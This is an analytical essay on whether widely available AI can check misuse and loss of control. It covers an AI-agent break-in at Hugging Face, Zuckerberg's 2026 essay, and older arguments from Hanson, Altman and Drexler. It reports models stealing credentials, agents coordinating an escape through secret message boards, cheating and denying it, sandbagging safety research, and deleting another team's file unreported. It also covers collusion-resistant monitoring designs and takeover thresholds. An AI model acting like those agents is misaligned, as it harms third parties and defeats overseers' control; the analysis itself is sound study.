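AI worked well in helping Hugging Face detect and reconstruct the break-in, but did not prevent it. By the time staff shut the agents out, the agents had copied credentials, moved through several internal systems and found what they were looking for. OpenAI says its models were after the solutions to the hacking test they were taking, and the names of the five datasets suggest that these held such material.

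Delangue told Fortune on July 20 that Hugging Face had probably caught the agents before the humans behind them could join in, which had helped it "win that cybersecurity battle more easily". A day later it emerged that no human had ordered the attack. The damage probably stayed small largely because the agents' goal was so limited. A criminal gang with the same access for two days could have tried to delete data or demand a ransom. Forlini reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack that same month, then found a new version aimed at trained AI models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backup. Hugging Face stores many models. It found no sign that the agents had altered any public ones, but a malicious intruder would have had good reason to try.

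Speed also favored the agents. Their 17,600 actions over four and a half days averaged about 160 an hour. At that rate, an intruder can take almost 2,000 more actions while an alert goes unread for 12 hours. AI monitoring can't fix this delay unless a person is on call or the owner lets the AI cut off access by itself, and Byrnes had explained why owners hesitate to give an AI that power.

The Hugging Face case shows that AI can find a break-in by other AI and shorten the investigation, and that a filter meant to stop criminals can block a victim. It doesn't show how often defenders succeed, partly because companies can only write about the break-ins they notice. OpenAI later found that during the same incident its models had also entered four accounts on four other services, using login details left exposed online. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners, and did not mention any who had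 noticed first. These intrusions were much smaller than the one at Hugging Face, but most targets don't have Hugging Face's monitoring.

AI safety researchers paid more attention to the attacker than to the defense. Ajeya Cotra took part in the independent investigation of the agents' behavior by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* collected other reactions, including that of an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon, who struck Scott Alexander as spooked. Platformer reported that safety experts thought the models had reached the level that OpenAI's own policy calls "critical", at which the company is supposed to halt further development until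 it has specified adequate safeguards. The safety researchers' response puts the duty to act on the developer, while Delangue and Ng put more of it on potential victims, who would defend themselves with open models.

Andreessen's legal remedy fits this case badly. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the American law against computer intrusion, and compared the incident to the Morris Worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988 and led to a conviction. A reader replied that prosecutors could prove intent in that case, but OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. If the reader is right, the law meant to deter attackers may not cover a company whose AI attacks somebody by accident. Schneier also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

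### Verified access for responders

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which offers its models for defense, and urged other defenders to apply. This may be sensible, since the models are very good at finding flaws, but Hugging Face has to trust OpenAI's control over them more than the events of July would justify.

Defenders could already apply for OpenAI's trusted access program before the attack, but enrolling might not have been enough. OpenAI's June help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, said the program did not remove all refusals. It also listed malware analysis, the study of malicious code, among the riskier tasks that could require a more specialized model. OpenAI has since renamed the program Daybreak Trusted Access. Approved users of its coding app can now turn on reduced refusals for a request, but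 the setting is off by default, so a responder in a hurry has to know it exists.

Anthropic reorganized its own *Cyber Verification Program* in October, without presenting the change as a response to the Hugging Face break-in. The program now has three levels. The lowest, Defense Access, explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, the work that the filters had blocked in July. Individuals can apply for it on an ordinary paid plan, which makes it much more practical for a small organization than running GLM-5.2. Anthropic reserves the higher levels for organizations that test defenses by attacking them with permission. It warns that its filters may still block some approved work.

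These verification programs check who the customer is and what work they do, and then let more requests through. This supplies some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said a model lacks, whereas a filter has to infer a stranger's purpose from one request. An intruder who steals a responder's login also gets the less restricted model, which is a realistic danger because the agents at Hugging Face did collect credentials. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to use a second proof of identity and to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting long-lived keys.

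Approval also takes time. Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days when it introduced the three levels. Under that target, a company that applied on July 13 could have waited until July 22, almost a week after Hugging Face published its disclosure. Anthropic has since set a two-day target for Defense Access, but the agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two days. A defender therefore has to enroll before an attack, just as it would have to set up an open model before one.

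The open model still has an advantage in privacy. Anthropic normally stores data from customers in the program to monitor for misuse, although some organizations are exempt. A company may prefer not to send anyone a log full of stolen passwords.

Many organizations also don't investigate their own break-ins. A hospital, for example, would probably call a security firm. Anthropic's approval normally covers only work on a customer's own systems, so a firm that wants to use the less restricted models for its clients needs a separate approval, which takes about another week. The hospital's access to good AI may therefore depend on whether the firm it calls has already applied.

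## Mark Zuckerberg in August 2026: superintelligence for everyone as a balance of power

On August 10, 2026, less than four weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Mark Zuckerberg cited the case in a 6,500-word Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, as a sign that widely available AI makes people safer. His 2024 letter had argued that institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check. In the new essay, he extends the argument to lawsuits, business, disease, tyranny and AI itself. He thinks everyone should have a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, because people with competing interests will then check one another.

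Zuckerberg rejects what he calls the conventional view, that with enough time developers can perfect one benevolent superintelligence for all of humanity. He writes that people want incompatible things, so any single system would have to favor some people's values over others'. Knapp (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, quotes him in late July calling such a system "literally impossible". He is right that no AI can take both sides in a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. But much alignment research is about the more basic problem of getting an AI to reliably do what anybody intends. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't start an epidemic or break into a stranger's server, so developers could make progress on that problem without settling whose values are best.

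### A lawyer and a security expert for everyone

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he writes, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has far more skill and money.

The example works because a court has a judge and fixed rules, so if both lawyers are equally good, neither side has an advantage and the facts decide the case. But the lawyers might not be equal. Meta plans to offer a free version of its agents and auction extra computing power, and Zuckerberg later argues that more computing power gets significantly more intelligence out of the same model. By that reasoning, a landlord who buys 1,000 times as much computing power as the tenant will have the better lawyer. The tenant may still do better than today, when many tenants have no lawyer.

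He then applies the same idea to hacking. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, he expects all systems to become more secure than they are now, because the AI would "help harden and update every system".

No judge decides whether a hack succeeds, and in this world the attackers have a superintelligence too, so the outcome depends on whether defenders fix security flaws before attackers exploit them. Millions of servers still run a version of PHP that gets no official fixes. A personal agent that works day and night could install updates for a shop owner who has never thought about security. Howard's version lacked this step, because most honest people had no reason to use their AI for defense. But the shop owner would have to let the agent change the shop's systems, so a mistake by the agent, or an attacker's instructions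 hidden in an email, could take the shop offline.

Both thought experiments compare a world in which one person has the AI with a world in which everyone has it. Most real policies lie somewhere in between, including one that Zuckerberg proposes. He wants AI labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can find and patch flaws in critical systems before the public gets the finished model. That would give defenders a head start, as Project Glasswing did. But he warns that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead, so the head start would usually last only as long as the remaining training. The typical case in the Glasswing calculation took 99 days from search to installed patch, so with a head start of two months, the patch would be installed more than a month after the model's release.

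Zuckerberg also misdescribes the Hugging Face case. He writes that the company relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities", but Hugging Face says the open model analyzed the record of the attack and staff closed the flaws. He expects superintelligence to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Machine-checked proofs like the ones Claude wrote for 123 libraries are a small start on this.

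### More power for the defenders

Zuckerberg repeats that defenders will have more computing power than criminals and terrorists, and adds that they will sometimes have more advanced models. He compares defenders to police and armies, which have more weapons than the public.

Defenders can have a more advanced model only if somebody withholds it from everyone else, at least for a while. Zuckerberg writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources", which would give institutions such as the police a lasting advantage. Elsewhere in the essay he wants a balance of power that favors individuals. A democracy can have both if courts and elections control the police. In that case, the courts and elections protect people from the state, and wide access to AI at most helps.

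The essay also promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what a person's agent is doing, much as WhatsApp encrypts messages. Zuckerberg wants labs to help law enforcement identify people who misuse their systems, but Meta couldn't read conversations in the private mode, so criminals would presumably choose it. According to Shimabukuro (2026), Jason Koebler of 404 Media complained that the essay leaves out the AI agents that people already use for scams and hacking.

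Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology, where he calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, and suggests this is because it is less profitable than hacking. He wants labs to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control the physical production of dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge.

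This plan resembles Howard's proposal to secure DNA printers and Narayanan and Kapoor's checks on DNA orders, and those measures are sensible. But waiting for examples is a poor policy when the first one could be an epidemic. Once a lab has published a model's weights, it also can't adjust by withdrawing them. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, objected that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta.)

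### Agents that check one another

Near the end of the essay, Zuckerberg addresses the danger that people lose control of AI. He proposes that as many people and businesses as possible have agents that pursue their owners' goals, and that these agents "check and compete with each other" as people do in a market. He adds that it would also help if several labs built models with different values.

Unlike LeCun's version, in which good AIs police bad ones, Zuckerberg's doesn't require any AI to be good for everybody. An agent that tried to rob a bank would face the agents of the bank, its depositors and its business partners, whose owners all have selfish reasons to stop it. Human institutions often work this way, as when rival companies report each other's violations or opposing lawyers expose each other's mistakes.

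Self-interest is less reliable when everyone shares the danger. If an AI is quietly taking over computers around the world, an agent that faithfully serves its owner will tend to leave stopping it to others, for the same reason that a water company spends too little on protecting its town. Somebody would have to pay for agents to watch for such threats, and the essay mostly leaves that to governments.

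Days before the essay appeared, one of Meta's own models got out of control in a small way and entered a real company's systems during a test, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, noted that AI models had hacked other companies on at least three occasions and asked what made Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

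Zuckerberg could answer that nobody has to control such a system perfectly if thousands of others can contain it. But those other systems would come from companies like Meta, which had just failed to keep a model inside a test. Shimabukuro quotes Tech Times, which wrote that an agent that escapes "is not safer because its weights are downloadable".

### Using an agent and being able to trust it

Zuckerberg writes that people will not give a personal agent sensitive tasks unless they trust it, so developers have to solve alignment before billions of people will adopt agents. He concludes that if billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. He thinks this should be enough for a safe future.

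The conclusion follows only if people never adopt something that doesn't deserve their trust, but they often do. Hospitals bought the sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases, and depositors trust banks that later fail. Wide adoption is good evidence that people find a product useful, but weaker evidence that it has no hidden faults.

In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, the startup Gray Swan measured how much models differ in one of those faults. It ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted how often the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 8.0% and 62.8%. If a billion people each had an agent that faced one such situation a day, the agents would cheat about 8 million times a day at the lowest of these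 rates and 628 million times at the highest.

Customers may not complain when an agent harms other people. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The person who asked for more space got it and might use the agent again, while the other team lost its file. Adoption depends mostly on whether owners are satisfied, so it would not reveal that an agent serves its owner at other people's expense. Zuckerberg's claim is about alignment to individuals' interests, so even if it were true, agents could still harm other people.

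Users can't easily scrutinize an agent either. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute measured cheating by having another AI read each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions, and it treats the results as a minimum because this monitor may have missed cases. Most customers see only the finished work and the agent's own account of it, so even a billion of them may notice less than one auditor with the full record.

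Zuckerberg's best reply would be that customers can learn from auditors. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products are very popular, so the market may already reward honesty somewhat. Public rankings should strengthen this effect, much as crash tests help car buyers. But InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, which complicates his essay's case for spreading open models. Openness can't fully explain the cheating, because the two worst models were closed.

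A good score also covers only what the test measured. OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research, which a test of ordinary tasks could easily miss. A capable AI with aims of its own would also have good reason to be helpful while people were deciding how far to trust it, and it would meet Zuckerberg's standard once billions of people had given it their passwords.

Advertising could widen the gap between how much people use Meta's agents and how much they trust them. Meta promises free agents to billions of people, and Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* argues that the public shouldn't trust an assistant that advertisers can pay to steer its user. Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping people achieve their own goals rather than Meta's, and keeping to that definition would rule out such steering. But people have used ad-funded services for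 decades, so their continued use of the agents would not prove that Meta had kept to it.

### When 1% of the computers outweigh the rest

A balance of power also requires that no single system pull far ahead. Zuckerberg raises this problem more openly than LeCun or Andreessen did, or than he did in his own 2024 letter. He writes that a self-improving AI might find ways to get "100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt" of data center power. It could then have more intelligence than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers.

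He doesn't say how small the fraction could be, but it can be calculated. Suppose the system runs on a share *s* of the world's computing power and gets *k* times as much intelligence from each computer as everyone else does. It outweighs the rest when *k* × *s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/(*k* + 1).

| Efficiency advantage | Share of the world's computing power needed to outweigh the rest | Share that everyone else must keep to prevent this |
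|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% | 80% |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 100 times | 0.99% | 99.01% |

With Zuckerberg's factor of 100, about 1% of the world's computing power is enough to reach the threshold. No criminal has that much, but several companies do. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) points out that Meta is one of five companies that together own two thirds of the world's computing power, an average of about 13% each. A company with the average share could reach the threshold by giving a self-improving system about 7% of its machines.

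The calculation simplifies a lot. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee greater power, since an AI that can think faster than everyone else still needs people or machines to act for it, and human institutions control the electricity. Efficiency gains also spread. If the system's lab shared the new methods with everyone, all computers would become 100 times as productive, and shares of computing power would matter again. Zuckerberg writes that competitors copy AI innovations within months. But he also calls a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable", which gives a lab a strong reason not to share.

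The simplest safeguard he mentions is that several labs might achieve recursive self-improvement at around the same time. How close the timing would have to be depends on how fast the systems improve. If efficiency doubled every eight weeks, a lab that started eight weeks late would face a rival twice as efficient, and could make up for that with twice the computing power. If efficiency doubled every week, the rival would be 256 times as efficient after the same delay. Zuckerberg adds that these systems could check each other if some were benevolent, but he doesn't think people should count on that.

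### What would hold the labs to it

Zuckerberg's main remedy is for people to direct the "significant majority" of all intelligence toward their own goals. Meta, other labs and cloud companies would build enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement, while committing most of it to people's personal agents.

If "significant majority" means 80% of the computing power, the remedy fails in Zuckerberg's own example. A self-improving system with the other 20% and a hundredfold advantage in efficiency would outweigh everyone's personal agents by 25 to 1. An 80% share is enough only while the system's advantage is less than fourfold, and at a hundredfold people would need more than 99%. Zuckerberg speaks of a majority of "intelligence", which would avoid this problem if he means it literally, but the labs would have to measure how efficient the system had become and keep taking computers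 away from it as it improved.

He also explains why labs would be reluctant to do this. Any lab that doesn't give substantial computing power to self-improvement will "inherently fall behind", he writes. The amount Meta needs to keep up therefore depends on how much its rivals use. If one of them raises the share of its computing power that goes to self-improvement from 10% to 30%, the others have to follow or accept losing the race, and each can tell itself that it would prefer to keep the promise.

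The essay names nobody who would check the shares or punish a lab for exceeding its limit. Zuckerberg writes that labs should watch a self-improving AI carefully and "coordinate and adjust" if they notice harmful behavior. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review each release. This is a real restriction on management, and Zuckerberg urges other labs to copy it. But it applies only to releases, and a self-improving system could become dangerous inside the company long before anyone proposed releasing it. *The Man Who Cannot Be Overruled Wants to Talk About Balance* (2026), a post on a personal blog, adds that Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so the directors can't dismiss him.

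A government could in principle enforce such a limit, because large data centers are hard to hide. Zuckerberg supports American controls on chip exports and considers them successful, so he accepts that a state can limit who has computing power. A similar rule at home might require labs to report how much computing power they use for self-improvement. Inspectors would have to decide what counts as self-improvement, since an experiment that an engineer requests and an AI designs could be classified either way. But the essay opposes any "rigid process" of government review. According to Yank-Jacobs, Zuckerberg argued in September that markets already give companies good reasons to keep their AI under control, and he wrote the safety statement that the heads of AI labs signed at the White House that month. President Trump called the statement "morally binding", and Yank-Jacobs calls it toothless.

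### Many owners, few models

Even if no system pulled ahead, the agents could all fail together. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so if a billion people each had their own agent, most of those agents would probably run on a handful of models. Agents running on the same model would share its flaws, despite having different instructions and memories.

If a company has three agents check every payment and each misses one fraud in ten, all three will miss the same fraud only once in 1,000, provided their mistakes are independent. But if they run on the same model and have the same blind spot, they will all miss the same one in ten, and the second and third agents add nothing. An attacker who discovers the blind spot can get every fraud past all three agents by designing it to fit.

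Updates create a similar danger. If Meta sent a faulty update to billions of agents overnight, the agents meant to detect the fault would have it too.

Having several labs whose models have different values, as Zuckerberg wants, would reduce this risk. But he also wants the law to protect distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs, and this could increase the risk. Distillation makes AI cheaper and lets small developers compete, but a model trained this way may also pick up the other model's mistakes, so 50 models on the market could be much less varied than they seem.

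Agents might also cooperate against the people who run them. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards, used them to coordinate their escape from a test environment, and recreated the boards after OpenAI found and deleted them. Those agents worked for one company and had the same goal, so they had no reason to oppose each other. The strength of Zuckerberg's proposal is that a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would have such a reason. But the proposal would protect people much less if training had given both agents a goal that neither owner chose, such as avoiding being switched off, because they would then have a reason to cooperate.

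### Access and control

The case against concentrated power is the most convincing part of the essay. Zuckerberg argues that the greatest danger would come from leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves, because no other system could then check them. The Hugging Face break-in gives this some support, because one of the models involved was a research prototype that no outsider could have tested. He is also right that a government or company with the only superintelligence would be hard to remove, even if it started with good intentions.

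Many critics agree that concentrated AI power is a danger. Newton calls it "terrifying". Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) agrees with the goal but calls him the last person anyone should trust to deliver it. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open models is important protection when AI can hack voting and benefits systems. But Lane said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its AI, even if that AI were fully open.

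Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralized AI for decades, made a more fundamental objection on the day the essay appeared. Shimabukuro reports that Goertzel agrees with Zuckerberg's stated goal but argues that spreading power evenly among a system's users does not give them any control over the system. If their agents all depended on Meta's computers and licenses, users would have access, but Meta would keep the power. Goertzel compares this to "home ownership in a company town". He also notes that Zuckerberg says almost nothing in the essay about how developers would build an AI's values.

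The objection is strongest against agents that Meta runs, because Meta can change them, raise their price or switch them off. It is weaker against open-weight models, which people can keep and run without Meta's permission. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a personal computer, on the same day as the essay. But according to the essay, Meta will publish only "some" models, and a model that fits on a laptop would be a weak check on a system that runs in a data center.

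Newton mainly objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has AI, even though the companies that build it can't yet reliably control it. He compares superintelligence to the dragons in the TV series *House of the Dragon*. The ruling family tamed them, more or less, by treating them as dangerous, and nobody proposed making the kingdom safer by giving everyone a dragon. Like the comparison with guns, the dragon comparison leaves out AI's ability to repair things. But it does show that Zuckerberg assumes each owner will be able to direct the AI they receive.

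Public oversight is another way to limit the labs' power, and it doesn't require giving everyone a superintelligence. Newton notes that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to create a way to slow and oversee AI development. One of them was Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research.

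## How these versions differ from the arguments made before 2022

The idea that many AI systems would keep one another in check is much older than ChatGPT. Before 2022, people who debated it wrote mostly for readers who already took superintelligence seriously. They worried less about criminals than about one project or machine becoming more powerful than everybody else. The most careful of them also spelled out what would have to be true for many systems to be safer than one.

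### Robin Hanson: why no project would leap ahead

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) republished the posts along with a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky called such rapid self-improvement "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, under which it takes weeks or hours, not years or decades.

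Hanson argued that no single AI system would pull far ahead of the others. The claim that good AI will beat bad AI depends on this condition, but Hanson was not making that claim. He thought innovation came from large numbers of people improving and copying each other's work. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with gears that lead to steam engines, which lead to railroads.

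Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build still better ones. Engelbart's team later demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing and hypertext. Hanson argued that if a small group could take over the world by improving its own tools, this group should have had a good chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. He concluded that most tools need a few big insights as well as thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

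In *Two draft papers*, a 2006 message to a mailing list, Hanson had already written that an isolated takeoff would require an AI with a far more effective way of producing knowledge, and that sharing knowledge internally would have to be vastly easier for it than sharing with outsiders. A modest advantage would not be enough, because people already share ideas within their own heads much more easily than with each other, yet most innovation comes from ideas that many people share.

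In the 2008 debate, Hanson also listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when each win brings resources for the next. It narrows when information leaks, when shared standards make the leaked information usable, and when competitors buy from one another, so that a winner's suppliers gain too. He advised anyone who feared that one competitor would dominate to promote the factors that narrow the gap.

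Yudkowsky replied that past inventions had not changed their inventors' brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would also get better at improving it. He compared this to a wheelbarrow that moves faster the farther it has been pushed. In 2011 he added that AI projects shared little of their work, much as species do not exchange genes.

Hanson's view on sharing has held up better than Yudkowsky's so far. Developers publish weights and train models on their rivals' outputs, and in December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best public closed one. But Yudkowsky was talking about a period when AI does the research, and a three-month lead could matter more then. Hanson granted in 2011 that Yudkowsky had a small chance of being right, and said somebody should be working on it.

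Hanson later predicted that the transition to an economy dominated by AI would take about a decade, which he considered "plenty of time" for ordinary testing to reveal alignment problems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes this and objects that Hanson had not explained why past growth trends should continue. More time also helps only if the tests work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research even though no intelligence explosion had shortened the time for testing.

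### OpenAI in 2015: many AIs against Dr. Evil

When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, they made an argument very close to today's slogan. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether their technology would empower a Dr. Evil who used it. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, quotes Altman's answer that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that likewise "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes Musk telling Levy that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

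*We Want AI To Be Widespread*, a blog post that excerpted the interview, called it interesting that a man who feared superintelligence wanted as many people as possible to have it. Musk and Altman wanted this because they feared a monopoly more. Altman compared a world of many AIs with one in which a single AI is a billion times more powerful than anything else. If that AI "goes off the rails", or Dr. Evil gets hold of it, nothing can counteract it. He could be right that a world of many AIs is safer, even if it is also very dangerous.

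Scott Alexander objected that Altman assumed people could control such an AI. He wrote that if even Dr. Evil could control the first superintelligence, that would be better news than anyone had a right to expect. He worried more about a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first.

Suppose Dr. Good discovers how to build a superintelligence and needs three years to make it safe, while Dr. Amoral would need five years to make the same discovery. If Dr. Good keeps the discovery secret, she finishes the safety work two years before Dr. Amoral can start building. If she publishes it, Dr. Amoral can build the AI at once and skip the safety work. Openness therefore lets the most careless person decide how soon a superintelligence is built, however many careful people have the same information.

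Alexander also said openness would be a good idea if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it, because the main danger would then be its owner gaining too much power. He doubted that these conditions held. Even if they did, he thought governments and competitors could probably deal with an AI monopoly, as they had with Microsoft. He compared OpenAI's plan to preventing a monopoly on uranium bombs by mailing every household instructions for a bomb that needs no uranium but tends to explode on the workbench.

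Progress since then has been more gradual than Alexander feared. His example of a sudden takeoff was an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has started building a ring around the sun by February 1. People have had years to study published models, which supports Altman's argument. But control remains a problem, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. Alexander has also come to see more value in openness. In a later essay for Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and could make the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

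OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, accepted much of Alexander's reasoning. Willison quotes him as writing that if takeoff is sudden and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who has enough hardware. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant only that everyone should benefit from the result. OpenAI did become less open, and in 2023 a friend of Greenspun's who worked there laughed when Greenspun asked whether he could download the source code.

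Safety researchers disagreed among themselves. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that many people justifiably feared leaving a few people with the power to create general AI and determine its values. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, revived this concern, warning that researchers increasingly need permission from a few secretive labs to work on the best AI. Konwinski argues that safety comes from correcting errors, so more good researchers should be looking for them. This case for openness is more modest than Altman's because it relies on researchers finding flaws, not on good AIs defeating bad ones.

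### Eric Drexler: checks that somebody has to design

Eric Drexler, an engineer and early theorist of nanotechnology, worked out the most detailed version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that very capable AI need not be a single mind with its own goals and could instead consist of many services that each do a limited task. A translation system, for example, might draw on extensive knowledge of chemistry and history and still only translate text.

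Drexler wanted to use such systems to check each other's work, including work on AI safety. The standard objection was that superintelligent systems would collude, covering up each other's lies instead of exposing them. He answered that this depends on circumstances that designers can control:

| Collusion is easier when | So designers should |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Use many systems |
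| The plot survives if some refuse | Let any one system expose it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Train them differently and give them opposing jobs |
| They meet repeatedly and see what the others do | Have each make a single decision, with most actions hidden from the rest |
| They all know that these things are true | Withhold information they don't need for the task |

Suppose a government wants a plan to protect its power grid. Several differently trained systems each propose one, and other systems look for faults in the proposals. Each system runs from a saved copy that remembers no earlier questions and receives only the information its task requires. To hide a weakness in its plan, a system would need every critic to stay silent, but it couldn't contact them or help them in return later. Drexler pointed out that engineers already have good reasons to seek competing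 proposals and independent reviews, so much of this would take little extra work.

A hypothetical example shows why the differences between the systems matter so much. Suppose each critic has a 90% chance of staying silent about a hidden weakness. If the critics decide independently, the chance that they all stay silent is about 35% with ten critics and 4% with thirty. If the thirty are copies that always decide alike, the chance is still 90%. Using many independent critics also produces more false objections. If each one wrongly objects to 2% of sound plans, at least one of thirty will object to about 45% of them, and somebody has to sort out which objections are real.

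The escape that OpenAI agents coordinated through message boards suggests that large numbers of agents give little protection without the other precautions in Drexler's design. It did not test the design itself, because nobody had arranged for the agents to check one another.

Drexler also considered a harder case, in which each system could infer that others like it exist and cooperate with them without any contact. He argued that such a system would also infer the existence of systems unlike itself, including judges and rivals, and would conclude that plotting was too risky. This argument depends on how different the systems are. Models that learned from much of the same text may have more in common than their designers intend, and it is hard to measure how much.

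His argument about collusion is also limited to systems that answer questions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a newsletter adaptation of it, discusses what would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested superintelligence, and has the same limit. An agent that works on the internet for months, remembers what happened and talks to other agents is much harder to isolate.

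For AI that does act in the world, Drexler proposed building defenses before any hostile superintelligence exists. AI systems would compete in simulations, some designing attacks and others defenses, under rules that favored the attackers. Governments or others would then install the winning defenses, with far more resources than they appeared to need in the simulations. Afterwards, they would keep monitoring what untrusted groups were physically able to do, and would block threats. Drexler distinguished an AI's abilities from its power over others. An AI that could break into any 2019 computer would have little power in a world whose defenders had prepared for it with equally good AI.

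This plan needs a lot of government, or something like it. Drexler wrote that crude security measures might require strong interventions or strict limits on people's physical resources, though he hoped better ones could be milder. In his version, good AI can contain bad AI partly because somebody is monitoring, whereas Andreessen used the prospect of such monitoring as an argument against restricting AI.

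### The conditions each version states

The table compares the versions published since 2022 on the six conditions the argument needs. "Stated" means the author says the condition holds or has to hold. "Assumed" means the author takes it for granted. "Denied" means the author rejects it or relies on defenses that work without it.

| Version | Defending AI is reliable | Defenders have comparable models | Resources produce defense | Defense arrives in time | Somebody does the defending | No runaway lead or joint failure | The mark most open to dispute |
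|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | Denied | Stated | Assumed | Assumed | Stated | Assumed | Reliability: he thinks AI has no goals that could go wrong |
| Howard, 2023 | Assumed | Stated | Stated | Assumed | Stated | Stated | Time: he would secure DNA printers, but not necessarily before release |
| Buterin, 2023–25 | Stated | Denied | Stated | Stated | Assumed | Stated | Models: air filters and most of his other defenses don't need one |
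| LeCun, 2024 | Stated | Stated | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Reliability: he says AI will be subservient, but treats this as easy |
| Zuckerberg, 2024 | Stated | Stated | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Reliability: he says public scrutiny guards against unintended harm |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025–26 | Denied | Denied | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Reliability: they want AI's help, but treat every system as possibly misaligned |
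| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Assumed | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Assumed | Lead: it uses a short lead, but would fail if an attacker had a long one |
| Delangue and Ng, 2026 | Assumed | Stated | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Time: Delangue calls open source the fastest route, not a fast enough one |
| Zuckerberg, 2026 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Assumed | Stated | Defenders: he expects self-interest to supply them, even against shared dangers |

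Seven of the nine versions state that defenders need comparable models, and the other two rely on defenses that don't need them. This is the condition that wide access to AI does most to meet. Five versions assume that the defense will arrive in time, and five assume that somebody will do the defending. Wide access does much less to ensure either.

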